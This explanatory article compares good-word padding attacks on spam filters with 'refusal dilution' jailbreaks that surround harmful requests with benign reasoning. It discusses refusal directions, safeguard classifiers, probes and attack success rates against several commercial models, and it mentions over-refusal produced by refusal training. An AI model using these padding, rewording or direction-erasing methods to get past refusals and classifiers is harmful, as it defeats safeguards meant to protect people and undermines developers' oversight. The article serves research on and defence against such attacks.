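# What adversarial spam filtering teaches about diluting a language model's refusal with benign text

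## What do a spam filter and a refusing language model have in common?

A spam filter sorts incoming email into messages to deliver and messages to block. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, similarly either answers a request or refuses it because it looks harmful. In both cases the outcome depends on text written by a stranger, and some of those strangers are trying to cause the wrong outcome.

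Starting around 2004, spammers padded their messages with innocent words to get them past statistical filters. Language models have a similar weakness, refusal dilution, in which they refuse a harmful request less often when it is surrounded by long harmless text or reasoning. In both cases, the text contains a payload (the spam offer or harmful request) and padding (the harmless material that changes how the system judges the whole text). How similar the two cases are depends on how each system makes its decision.

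### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

Early anti-spam products mostly searched for listed words. According to *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), a trade-press explainer, this failed because words like "unsubscribe" also appear in legitimate mail and because spammers soon switched to spellings like "V1agra". A statistical filter instead estimates from examples how strongly each word indicates spam. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), by Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, described an early filter of this kind. The method became popular after the programmer Paul Graham posted his essay "A Plan for Spam" in August 2002.

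The most popular version was the naive Bayes filter. Its builder collects messages that people have already labeled as spam or legitimate, and counts what share of each pile contains a given word. A word that appears in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail is eight times as common in spam, so its presence multiplies the odds of spam by eight. The "naive" part is the assumption that, within each pile, words occur independently of one another. This is plainly false ("credit" and "card" travel together), but it lets the filter multiply the ratios for all the words. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, which Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write as

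$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid X)}{P(\text{legit}\mid X)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i}\log\frac{P(X_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid \text{legit})}$$

Here X is the message and each X_i is one of its features, usually a word. The first term on the right reflects what share of incoming mail is spam. Every later term is a word's weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

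Our example is the message "Cheap pills until Monday", with invented word frequencies. We assume that half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero. We count only the words that are present, though a full model can also score absent ones.

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Ratio | Weight (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 8% | 1% | 8 | +2.08 |
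| pills | 4% | 0.2% | 20 | +3.00 |
| until | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Monday | 1% | 5% | 0.2 | −1.61 |

The weights add up to 3.47, which corresponds to odds of 32 to 1, or a 97% probability of spam. If the filter blocks anything above odds of 9 to 1 (a score of 2.20), this message goes to the junk folder. One more word with the same weight as "Monday" would lower the score to 1.86, and the filter would deliver the message even though it still offers the pills.

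Real filters do the same thing with far more words. Lowd and Meek trained theirs on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled, which gave them just under 290,000 features. They also tested a maximum entropy filter, better known as logistic regression. It too adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold, but its training picks the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail, whereas naive Bayes calculates them from word counts. Some of the safeguards around language models also compare a weighted sum with a threshold.

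### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam message that it delivers. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate mail that the filter blocks. Recall is the share of spam that it catches, so a filter with 95% recall misses 5% of spam.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose a filter with a threshold of 2.20 catches 950 of 1,000 spam messages and wrongly blocks 20 of 1,000 legitimate ones. Its owner thinks 20 is too many and raises the threshold to 4.60, or odds of 99 to 1. The filter now blocks perhaps 2 legitimate messages, but it catches only 850 spam messages, and "Cheap pills until Monday" is one of those it misses.

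The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For most people, losing a legitimate email is worse than receiving an unwanted advertisement, and Sahami and colleagues built this difference into their filter's decisions. The harm also varies with the reader. *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* points out that press releases look a lot like spam, but a working journalist needs them.

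The trade-off also makes recall meaningless on its own, since a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall. Researchers therefore usually fix the false positive rate and compare the spam that different filters miss. Lowd and Meek fixed it at 10%. They conceded that this might sound excessive and attributed part of it to users who had mislabeled their mail.

Changing the threshold cannot make a filter better at telling spam from legitimate mail. Reducing missed spam and wrongly blocked mail at once requires better features or better training.

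### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text, which gives it no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals of some harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals made up about 5% of the training examples, which was often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of harmful prompts. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

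For years, safety training taught models to make a yes-or-no judgment on the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how brittle the result could be. They asked the company's o3 model the same technical question about pyrotechnics in two wordings, one neutral and one that sounded more malicious. The model answered the first in full and refused the second. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to judging the answer instead of the request. A grader scores each answer for safety and helpfulness and multiplies the two scores, so an unsafe answer scores zero however useful it is, and a partial answer can score higher than a flat refusal.

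Refusal training can also teach a model to react to the wrong part of a request. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), harmless parts of the harmful training prompts become triggers, and the model then refuses innocent requests that resemble them, an error called over-refusal. A spam filter makes a similar mistake when it blocks legitimate mail for containing "Monday", a word it has seen mostly in spam.

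Refusal has a surprisingly simple trace in a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for every token (a word or piece of a word). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones for each of 13 open chat models. They called the difference a refusal direction. The models mostly stopped refusing when the researchers erased this direction, and refused even harmless requests, such as one about the benefits of yoga, when they added it.

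The single direction turned out to be a simplification. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes later work that found families of such directions, and a separate direction for whether the model represents a request as harmful. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from 11 sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal, and many of them pointed quite different ways. Yet strengthening any one of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, much as a spam filter with a stricter threshold blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail.

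The trade-off holds within one model but is a poor guide to differences between models. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful ones, while the rates for DeepSeek-R1-7B were 0.26% and 29.71%. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both counts (0.80% and 0.16%), and Airavata-7B did badly on both (40.70% and 11.70%). These are small models, well behind the current frontier, but the results show that making a model safer doesn't require a fixed increase in over-refusal.

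### The layers around the model

Developers do not rely on refusal training alone. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, say that current training methods are not robust enough to stop determined misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes protecting its GPT-6 Astra model with the model's own refusals, classifiers that run alongside it, and offline detection of abuse. OpenAI also tested Astra with cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, which leaves about one in twelve for the other layers to handle.

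A safeguard classifier is a separate model that checks the main model's input or output and can block it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system in which one classifier checks the user's input and another checks the answer as the model produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, whose classifiers check the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because some answers look harmless on their own but not in context.

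These classifiers also have thresholds, and because there is so much harmless traffic, only a tiny false positive rate is tolerable. The earlier system refused 0.38% of production traffic, or 3,800 exchanges per million, and the later one flagged 0.05%, or 500 per million. Presumably most of these exchanges were harmless.

Developers sometimes deliberately accept many more false positives. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research questions. Loosening the threshold alone would probably have let more of those questions through.

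The third kind of safeguard, the activation probe, is a small classifier that works on the main model's activations. The main model computes these anyway, so a probe adds little computation, and Google has put probes into production for Gemini. The simplest type is again logistic regression, with activations as inputs instead of words. It multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, averages the results over the whole text, and compares the average with a threshold.

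Probes used to be worse detectors than full language models, but the gap has closed and in one case reversed. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) compared a more elaborate probe with a language model that monitored the text. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for the text monitor.

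### Attacks on a trained filter and attacks on its training

An adversary can attack a learning system in two ways, and the defenses differ. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced the standard terms for them. An exploratory attack leaves the system's training alone and looks for inputs that the trained system misjudges. A causative attack alters the training through the data the system learns from. The good-word attack, in which a spammer adds legitimate-looking words to get past a filter already in use, is exploratory. Bayesian poisoning, in which a spammer sends mail to corrupt what the filter learns next, is causative.

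Barreno and colleagues also classified attacks by the damage they do. An integrity attack gets something bad accepted as good. An availability attack causes so many errors, on both good and bad inputs, that the system becomes useless and its owner may switch it off. Their running example was a network intrusion detector. In a later version of the taxonomy, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues applied it to SpamBayes, a popular statistical spam filter.

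The distinction applies fairly well to language models too. Typing a jailbreak into a chatbot is exploratory, since the conversation does not change the model's trained weights. A causative attack would have to influence the examples the developer uses to train the next model or classifier. A system that keeps learning from new data can adapt to new exploratory attacks, but Barreno and colleagues warned that this continued learning may also make causative attacks easier.

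### One verdict on a text the adversary can extend

A spammer selling pills has to mention them in a form buyers will recognize, but can put anything in the rest of the message. Similarly, a user making a harmful request has to include it in some form, but can surround it with any other text. The spam filter or language model then has to make a single decision about the whole text.

The training labels are often just as coarse. People label an email as spam without marking which words made it so, and Cunningham and colleagues likewise trained their probes with one label for a whole exchange. Alfano and colleagues object that such labels make it hard to tell whether a probe can distinguish a harmful request from the harmless reply that follows it, so they labeled separate passages instead.

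The two systems also differ in how padding can affect them. Naive Bayes gives "pills" the same weight whatever words surround it, so padding can only offset the payload's effect on the score. In a language model, the activations for each token depend on the text before it, so padding might also change how the model interprets the payload itself. A defense against the first effect may not work against the second.

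Spam filter builders have dealt with padding for about twenty years. They have tried scoring parts of a message separately, looking for features that padding cannot change, retraining the filter, and acting on things other than the text. Which of these defenses would also keep a language model's refusal from weakening, and which depend on something specific to email?

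## How did good-word attacks get spam past filters?

Spammers began attacking statistical filters almost as soon as people installed them. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) observed that the only ways past a Bayesian filter are to add good tokens or use fewer bad ones, and that spammers were trying both. He was not very worried, because his own filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam. In December 2002 he had already argued that padding spam with neutral words would fail. To outweigh incriminating words, a spammer would need words that appear unusually often in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as friends' names or work jargon, and those differ for every recipient.

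Over the next few years, researchers tested how well a spammer could evade a filter using words anyone can look up, and how much it helped to know the filter's decisions.

### Random words and common words

Graham-Cumming, the programmer behind the open-source Bayesian filter POPFile, attacked his own program in 2004. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), he recalls that adding random words to a short spam message got only 0.04% of the padded copies past the filter.

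His second attack used feedback from the recipient's mail program. Each message contained a web bug, a remote image that the program fetches when it displays the message, so the sender learns which copies got through. Graham-Cumming trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in those copies. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message delivered. He considered the attack impractical, and a mail program that doesn't load remote images defeats it.

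The words that worked, such as "Berkshire" and "Marriott", were also peculiar to his own mail. A contributor to *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list thread from February 2004, guessed that the mail's owner had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. "Berkshire" was not a good word in the contributor's own mail, which matched Graham's prediction. The contributor had occasionally seen spammers use an easier way to find personal good words: they reply to something the victim has posted on a public mailing list and quote the whole post, which almost certainly contains some of the victim's good words. Even this takes far more work than sending one identical message to millions of addresses.

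Later in 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested whether common words work better than random ones. They took one very short spam message advertising spyware removal and made 1,000 padded copies at each of seven lengths, from 10 to 400 added words. They drew the words for one batch from a dictionary, and for another from a list of common English words without the spammy ones. They ran the copies through two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. SpamBayes labels each message as spam, legitimate or unsure. The table shows how many of each 1,000 copies SpamBayes labeled legitimate or unsure.

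| Words added | Dictionary words: unsure | Dictionary words: legitimate | Common words: unsure | Common words: legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 63 | 0 | 228 | 0 |
| 50 | 516 | 0 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 978 | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| 200 | 731 | 269 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 142 | 858 | 0 | 1,000 |

Adding 100 common words to spam worked better than adding 400 dictionary words. Graham-Cumming's later summary, that 50 common words were enough to get spam past SpamBayes, is true only if a rating of "unsure" counts as getting past.

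CRM114 caught every copy, although the same padding got spam past another statistical filter. Common words even pushed CRM114's score further toward spam, perhaps because the random strings contained sequences of words that it associated with spam.

These numbers probably overstate how vulnerable SpamBayes was in practice. All the copies came from a single message, and critics objected that the message had almost no header information, which most Bayesian filters use heavily. It is also unclear why dictionary words worked against SpamBayes when they had failed against POPFile. Wittel and Wu suggested that the filters' training mail or scoring methods might explain the difference.

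### Choosing good words without feedback

Lowd and Meek worked on a much larger scale. They trained their two Hotmail filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages, then tested them on 10,000 newer messages that other users had received in the first eight days of May 2004. Unlike the filters Graham had in mind, each of these served everyone, because individual users had labeled too few messages to train their own. A spammer could therefore use words that were good for Hotmail users in general, without knowing about anyone's friends or job.

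Lowd and Meek compared the two filters by rescaling their weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding a good word with a weight of −0.01 then moves that message 1% of the way to the threshold, and adding any set of words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. If the words have an average weight of −w, the spammer needs about 1/w of them to get that half through.

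They first considered a spammer with no feedback, who has to guess, and tried three ways of guessing:

- Random words from an English dictionary.
- The most frequent words in ordinary English, taken from 1987 Reuters news articles, collections of written and spoken British English, and 1992 posts on the discussion network Usenet.
- Words that are frequent in one of those collections compared with how often they appear in a public archive of spam.

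Adding dictionary words made a message look more like spam on average. By 2004 most email was spam, and much of that spam already contained random words, so an obscure word that a filter had encountered before had probably come from spam. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, add that people writing real mail use a narrower vocabulary than a dictionary's.

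Frequent words helped only a little, because many of them are frequent in spam too. Getting the median spam message through took between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the collection and the filter. Comparing frequencies to find words that are common in normal English but scarce in spam worked much better. The best list for naive Bayes needed 112 words, and the best for maximum entropy needed 149.

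Those two figures come from different lists. The Reuters list needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy. The Usenet list needed 149 against maximum entropy but 257 against naive Bayes, the most of the four lists. A spammer who did not know which kind of filter Hotmail used would have needed about 256 words to be reasonably sure of getting the median message through. Lowd and Meek extrapolated all of these figures from typical word weights rather than counting the words added to real messages.

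Lowd and Meek briefly tried a false positive rate of 5% instead of 10%, and the filters became easier to fool, so the 10% rate did not cause the weakness. This makes sense, because a lower false positive rate requires a higher spam threshold, and a blocked message's score then has to drop less to get below it.

### What yes-or-no answers add

A spammer who has an account behind the filter can do much better by sending test messages and checking which ones arrive, without needing to see the filter's scores. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, then changes one word at a time until the verdict flips. This yields a message that the filter only just blocks. The spammer then sends that message repeatedly, each time with a different extra word, and any word that gets it delivered is a good word.

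The quick version of this attack stops once it has enough good words. A slower version also looks for the strongest ones. It first adds a spammy word to the borderline message, so that only good words strong enough to outweigh that word get the message through. Lowd and Meek ran both versions 100 times against each filter. The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam past each filter, with the average number of test messages in brackets.

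| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on how much mail the filter handles. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 to get 10 million messages delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many against a filter protecting 1,000 accounts. The simpler attack often needed far fewer tests than its average, finding 100 good words with under 1,000 tests in over 60% of runs.

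The maximum entropy filter was better on ordinary mail, where it missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. Without feedback, it was also somewhat harder to fool. With feedback, it was much easier to fool because its strongest good word weighed −0.63, enough to cover 63% of the distance to the threshold, while the strongest in naive Bayes weighed −0.13. The average good word had nearly the same weight in both filters (−0.024 for naive Bayes and −0.023 for maximum entropy).

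The difference comes from training. Maximum entropy training doesn't tie a word's weight to its counts, as naive Bayes does, and it gave some words very large weights. A spammer without feedback rarely guesses these words. In the best blind attack on the maximum entropy filter, an added word contributed about 0.007 on average (1/149), so the strongest word was worth over 90 typical guesses. For naive Bayes, the same calculation gives about 15. Feedback lets the spammer find the strongest words, and in the maximum entropy filter these were much further above the typical guess.

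Lowd and Meek tried to fix this by retraining the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty might have helped more, while making the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

They also padded actual spam, adding random words from a list of 1,000 good ones until the message got through or had 100 extra words. When the list held the first good words found, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam and maximum entropy blocked 99.8% less. When it held the strongest words, naive Bayes blocked 87% less and maximum entropy more than 99.9% less. The only effective remedy they found was to retrain the filters often on examples of the padded spam.

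### One weak word, a thousand times

A spammer does not need strong words, because weak ones also add up. Guillion and Graham-Cumming showed this with POPFile, which at the time counted every repetition of a word separately. They added the word "one" a thousand times to a real drug advertisement that POPFile had given odds of about 5,800 to 1 of being spam, a score of 8.67 in natural logarithms.

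The word "one" was almost neutral. POPFile rated it 54% legitimate and 46% spam, which gives it a weight of about −0.14. But a thousand copies add up to −143, which brought the message's final score to about −134, and POPFile classified it as legitimate with near certainty. Just 61 copies would have made the odds even.

Guillion and Graham-Cumming also looked at the filters of several long-time POPFile users. Of the 100 most common English words that POPFile did not already ignore, between 50% and 80% leaned toward legitimate mail. This is a problem for Graham's argument because weak good words are widely shared, even if strong ones are personal. In a filter that adds up weights without limit, enough weak words can outweigh any payload.

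This attack is easy to stop. POPFile could cap how often one word counts, ignore nearly neutral words, or extend its list of ignored common words. Filters such as SpamBayes, which count a word once per message, were never vulnerable to it. But these fixes address repeated or nearly neutral words, so they do little against a message containing many different words that each strongly suggest legitimate mail.

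### Padding that reads like real mail

A list of unrelated words looks odd, so a filter might try to detect it. In 2005, Lowd and Meek doubted that this would work for long. They suggested that a spammer could instead search the internet for paragraphs rich in good words or use a language model to write sentences containing them.

Webb, Chitti and Pu (2006), in *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, tested this more natural kind of padding. They trained filters on about half a million spam messages and about as many legitimate ones from many sources, roughly a hundred times more than other researchers used. The attack combined spam with text from legitimate messages, which Pu, Webb and colleagues (2006), in *Towards the Integration of Diverse Spam Filtering Techniques*, call camouflage. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance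 Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, report that accuracy fell from about 98% on ordinary mail to between 50% and 75% on the camouflaged messages. More training data had made the filters very accurate without making them robust. The spammer also didn't need a list of good words, because text copied from legitimate mail already contains many of them.

### Neural filters

Two studies from 2025 found that padding still works against newer neural-network filters, even though these can consider word order and context instead of simply adding up word weights. One might expect such a filter to notice that a paragraph about linguistics has nothing to do with the sales pitch beside it. Both studies tested small models that are far behind current ones.

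Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained spam filters based on two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT. They found good words by attacking an older type of classifier, a support vector machine, rather than by testing these filters. They then reused 11 words for a collection of emails from the energy company Enron and 23 for a collection built around a linguistics mailing list. They inserted the words at different places in the message, either as a bare list or within sentences.

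On the Enron mail, the fully trained filters missed about 1% of spam without an attack. They missed all of it when the padding came at the beginning, 33% to 50% when it came after the first sentence, and 2% to 5% when it came at the very end. Padding with sentences worked slightly better overall than padding with bare lists, but not consistently.

Tang and Li attribute the effect of position to the way language models use earlier text to interpret later text. Truncation could also explain it, because their filters processed only the first 32 tokens of each message. Padding at the beginning may have pushed the spam past that limit, and padding at the end of a longer email would itself have been cut off. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. However, padding after the first sentence often left some of the spam within the limit, so the experiment does show that good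 words found using one type of filter can work against a very different one.

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, tested six neural filters on Enron mail. The five they built from scratch had room for 350 words instead of 32 tokens. One of their attacks added a single legitimate-looking sentence to each spam message. They chose the sentence using word scores from only one of the six filters, a recurrent network that processes words in order. The table leaves out their convolutional network because its reported results for this attack look mislabeled.

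| Filter | Missed spam before (of 3,247) | Missed spam after |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 39 | 90 |
| Recurrent network with attention | 34 | 274 |
| Simple dense network | 37 | 594 |
| Small transformer | 82 | 164 |
| DistilBERT (a compact version of BERT) | 162 | 519 |

Hotoğlu and colleagues describe the filters as highly resilient to this attack because overall accuracy fell only a little for most of them. That seems generous, since the dense network missed 16 times as much spam as before, and DistilBERT, the only filter pretrained on large amounts of general text, missed three times as much. Still, adding a single sentence left most spam blocked, and the damage varied widely between filters, as it had between SpamBayes and CRM114 in 2004.

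### Padding the recipient never sees

Tang and Li point out that a message opening with irrelevant text may get past the filter, only for the recipient to dismiss it. Spammers can avoid this by hiding that text. Most email uses HTML, the markup language of web pages, and its styling rules can keep text in a message from appearing on the screen.

Computerworld's *Uh-oh* covered a talk in the early 2000s in which Graham-Cumming described the trick of putting innocent words in white letters on a white background. In January 2025, the security group Cisco Talos reported seeing more of this trick, which it called hidden text salting. SC Media's *Hidden text salting in scam emails ramps up* dates the increase to the second half of 2024.

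Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* reports on hidden text, or "salt", found in emails monitored from March 2024 to July 2025. Senders hide the text by shrinking it to nothing, making it transparent, or putting it in a box with no width. A fake PayPal message contained an invisible sentence saying that an order had arrived, and a phishing email posing as a health insurer contained a hidden line about soup recipes. Senders also use salt for purposes other than good-word padding. Some put invisible characters between the letters of a brand name so that a filter looking for the name does not find it. One English phishing email contained hidden French words that confused Microsoft's language detection, which may cause a filter that relies on the detected language to misjudge the message.

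To see whether language models are vulnerable too, Cisco Talos considered a filter that gives an email's full HTML to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and asks about the email's intent and sentiment. For one phishing email, adding a little hidden text, a technique called salting, changed the sentiment from "neutral" to "positive". In another test, it changed the intent from "Request Action", which was correct, to "Schedule Meeting". These are two hand-made examples, not a measured success rate, and Talos calls the effect of salting on email defenses underexplored.

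Hidden text can also reveal spam. In a sample from August 2025, Talos found concealed content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. But it isn't proof, because marketers hide tracking images and many legitimate emails contain separate layouts for phones and computers, showing only one at a time. Talos therefore places more emphasis on removing hidden text before any classifier processes the message, so that spammers have to put any padding where the recipient can see it.

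## How does benign text weaken a model's refusal?

Many recent language models are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. This could make refusal more reliable by giving the model more opportunity to recognize that a request is harmful. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted many kinds of attack better when they reasoned for longer, with some important exceptions.

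Zhao, Fu and colleagues reported the opposite in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (October 2025). Their attack pads a harmful request with a long stretch of harmless puzzle-solving. They proposed that as benign text builds up, the harmful words have less influence on the model's internal refusal signal, an effect they called refusal dilution. Their measurements inside the model support this explanation better than their much-quoted success rates do.

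### The pilot experiment

Zhao and colleagues began with s1-32B, an open model whose reasoning length is easy to control. They kept the harmful request the same and varied how long the model reasoned. The model complied 27% of the time when a short placeholder replaced its reasoning, 51% when it reasoned normally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged long, step-by-step reasoning.

These differences are large, but the extra text in the pilot was the model's own reasoning about the harmful request, not padding. The long-reasoning condition also changed the prompt, so the model might have complied because of the instruction to work carefully through the problem rather than the length of its reasoning.

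### Measuring the refusal signal

The next experiments used Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers (the successive processing steps that every token goes through). Zhao and colleagues computed its refusal direction by the same subtraction that Arditi and colleagues had used. Because the result depends on the layer and the token position, they chose the direction that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behavior little. That direction came from layer 25, four tokens from the end of the prompt.

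They then tested whether this direction causes refusal. Erasing it raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it while the model read harmless requests cut compliance from 94% to 1%. Refusal in this reasoning model therefore depends on the same kind of signal as in ordinary chat models.

To measure how strong the signal is for a particular text, they calculated

$$R = \langle h_{\text{last}}, v_{\text{refusal}} \rangle$$

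Here h_last is the list of activations at the last token of the input, and v_refusal is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. R is thus a weighted sum, like a spam filter's score, except that each activation already depends on the preceding text.

Zhao and colleagues measured R with reasoning of six lengths, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. R in the later layers fell as the reasoning got longer, both for harmful requests and for disguised harmful ones. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, showed the same pattern. According to Zhao and colleagues, the signal eventually drops below the level needed for a refusal, and the model complies.

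### Attention to the harmful words

When a language model processes a token, it uses attention to draw information from other tokens. Each layer contains many attention heads, and each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens available to it. Tokens that receive less weight contribute less to what the model computes next.

Adding text lowers the average weight per token even if nothing else changes. To cancel out this effect, Zhao and colleagues divided the total attention on the harmful words in the prompt by the total on the puzzle words in the prompt. If a head gives token j a score of s_j, its attention weight a_j and the ratio are

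$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \frac{\sum_{j\in \text{harmful}} a_j}{\sum_{j\in \text{puzzle}} a_j}=\frac{\sum_{j\in \text{harmful}} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{j\in \text{puzzle}} e^{s_j}}$$

Extra text adds terms to the sum over k, but that sum is the same for every token, so it cancels in the ratio. Suppose the harmful words get 10% of the attention and the puzzle words get 30%. If more text halves both, to 5% and 15%, the ratio is still one third.

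In Qwen3-14B, the ratio fell as the reasoning got longer, most clearly in layers 15 to 35. The puzzle was therefore gaining attention relative to the harmful words. This goes beyond the simplest version of dilution, in which harmful words matter less because they make up a smaller share of the text. However, memory limits restricted these measurements to between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens of reasoning, less than a tenth of the longest reasoning used to measure R.

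Zhao and colleagues next selected the 60 heads whose ratio fell most consistently with length and tested the effect of switching heads off. With all 60 off, R no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Switching off six of the selected heads weakened the refusal signal more than switching off six random heads. Selected heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in later layers.

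These results are good evidence that the selected heads help produce the refusal signal, but weaker evidence that padded requests succeed because these heads attend less to the harmful words. A more direct test would be to restore these heads' attention to the harmful words in a padded prompt and see whether the model refuses again.

*Attention Slipping* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It found that two existing jailbreak defenses worked better the more they restored attention to the harmful words. But it also found that this attention falls during several kinds of jailbreak, including ones that don't depend on long text. Falling attention may therefore be common to many successful jailbreaks, whatever causes it.

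### What the headline success rates include

Zhao and colleagues tested the full attack on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table compares its success rate with the highest rate among three earlier attacks on reasoning models.

| Model | Best earlier attack | Zhao and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 65% | 94% |
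| Grok 3 mini | 66% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22% | 94% |

These were serious failures in models that people were using in 2025, and the researchers told the developers about them before publishing. But the figures don't show how much of the attack's success came from the padding, because the attack also reworded the harmful requests and used an automated process to revise the prompts based on the target model's responses.

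Rewording and feedback could each have a large effect. Rewording alone made OpenAI's o3 refuse a pyrotechnics question it had otherwise answered, and feedback greatly reduced the number of good words Lowd and Meek's spammer needed. To isolate the effect of the padding, an experiment would have to keep the wording of each request fixed and vary only the amount of harmless text around it.

A smaller experiment on GPT-5-mini casts doubt on whether longer reasoning weakens refusal. The attack succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. With only 50 requests, the gap between the highest and lowest figures is four requests, which could easily be chance. If more reasoning steadily diluted refusal, success should have risen with effort. Because the attack worked so often with minimal reasoning, most of its effect on this model probably came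 from the prompt. Zhao and colleagues caution that the effort setting may not directly control how long the model reasons.

### Longer reasoning without an attack

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, varied reasoning length more directly. They gave open reasoning models harmful requests from 45 categories, with reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the requests at every budget, and the other models' refusal rates changed only slightly. If length alone weakened refusal, a 160-fold increase should have had a visible effect. Longer reasoning did contain harmful material more often, which matters when users can read it.

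Part of the explanation may be that whether a model refuses is largely settled before it starts reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple classifier on the activations at the first token of the reasoning. In four open models, the classifier predicted whether the model would refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. The outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the reasoning, and forcing the model to continue past its natural stopping point made no difference.

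Ri and colleagues also found that the signal was weak while the model read most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end. They did not test padded requests. If the same pattern holds for padded requests, harmless text in the prompt could weaken refusal more than an equal amount of harmless reasoning after it, which would fit the GPT-5-mini results.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the written reasoning can still determine whether a model refuses a prompt that it refuses only some of the time. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), researchers altered a reasoning model's activations to suppress refusal and had it write new reasoning, after which it complied with 94% of harmful requests. When they kept that reasoning but stopped altering the activations, compliance dropped to 48%. Some of the refusal signal is therefore in the written reasoning, so measuring along a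 single activation direction can miss part of it.

### A sudden drop instead of a gradual decline

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) offer a different account of why reasoning models comply. They trained a probe to predict refusals and tracked its score through the reasoning. In models with poor safety training, the score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and then fell abruptly in the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

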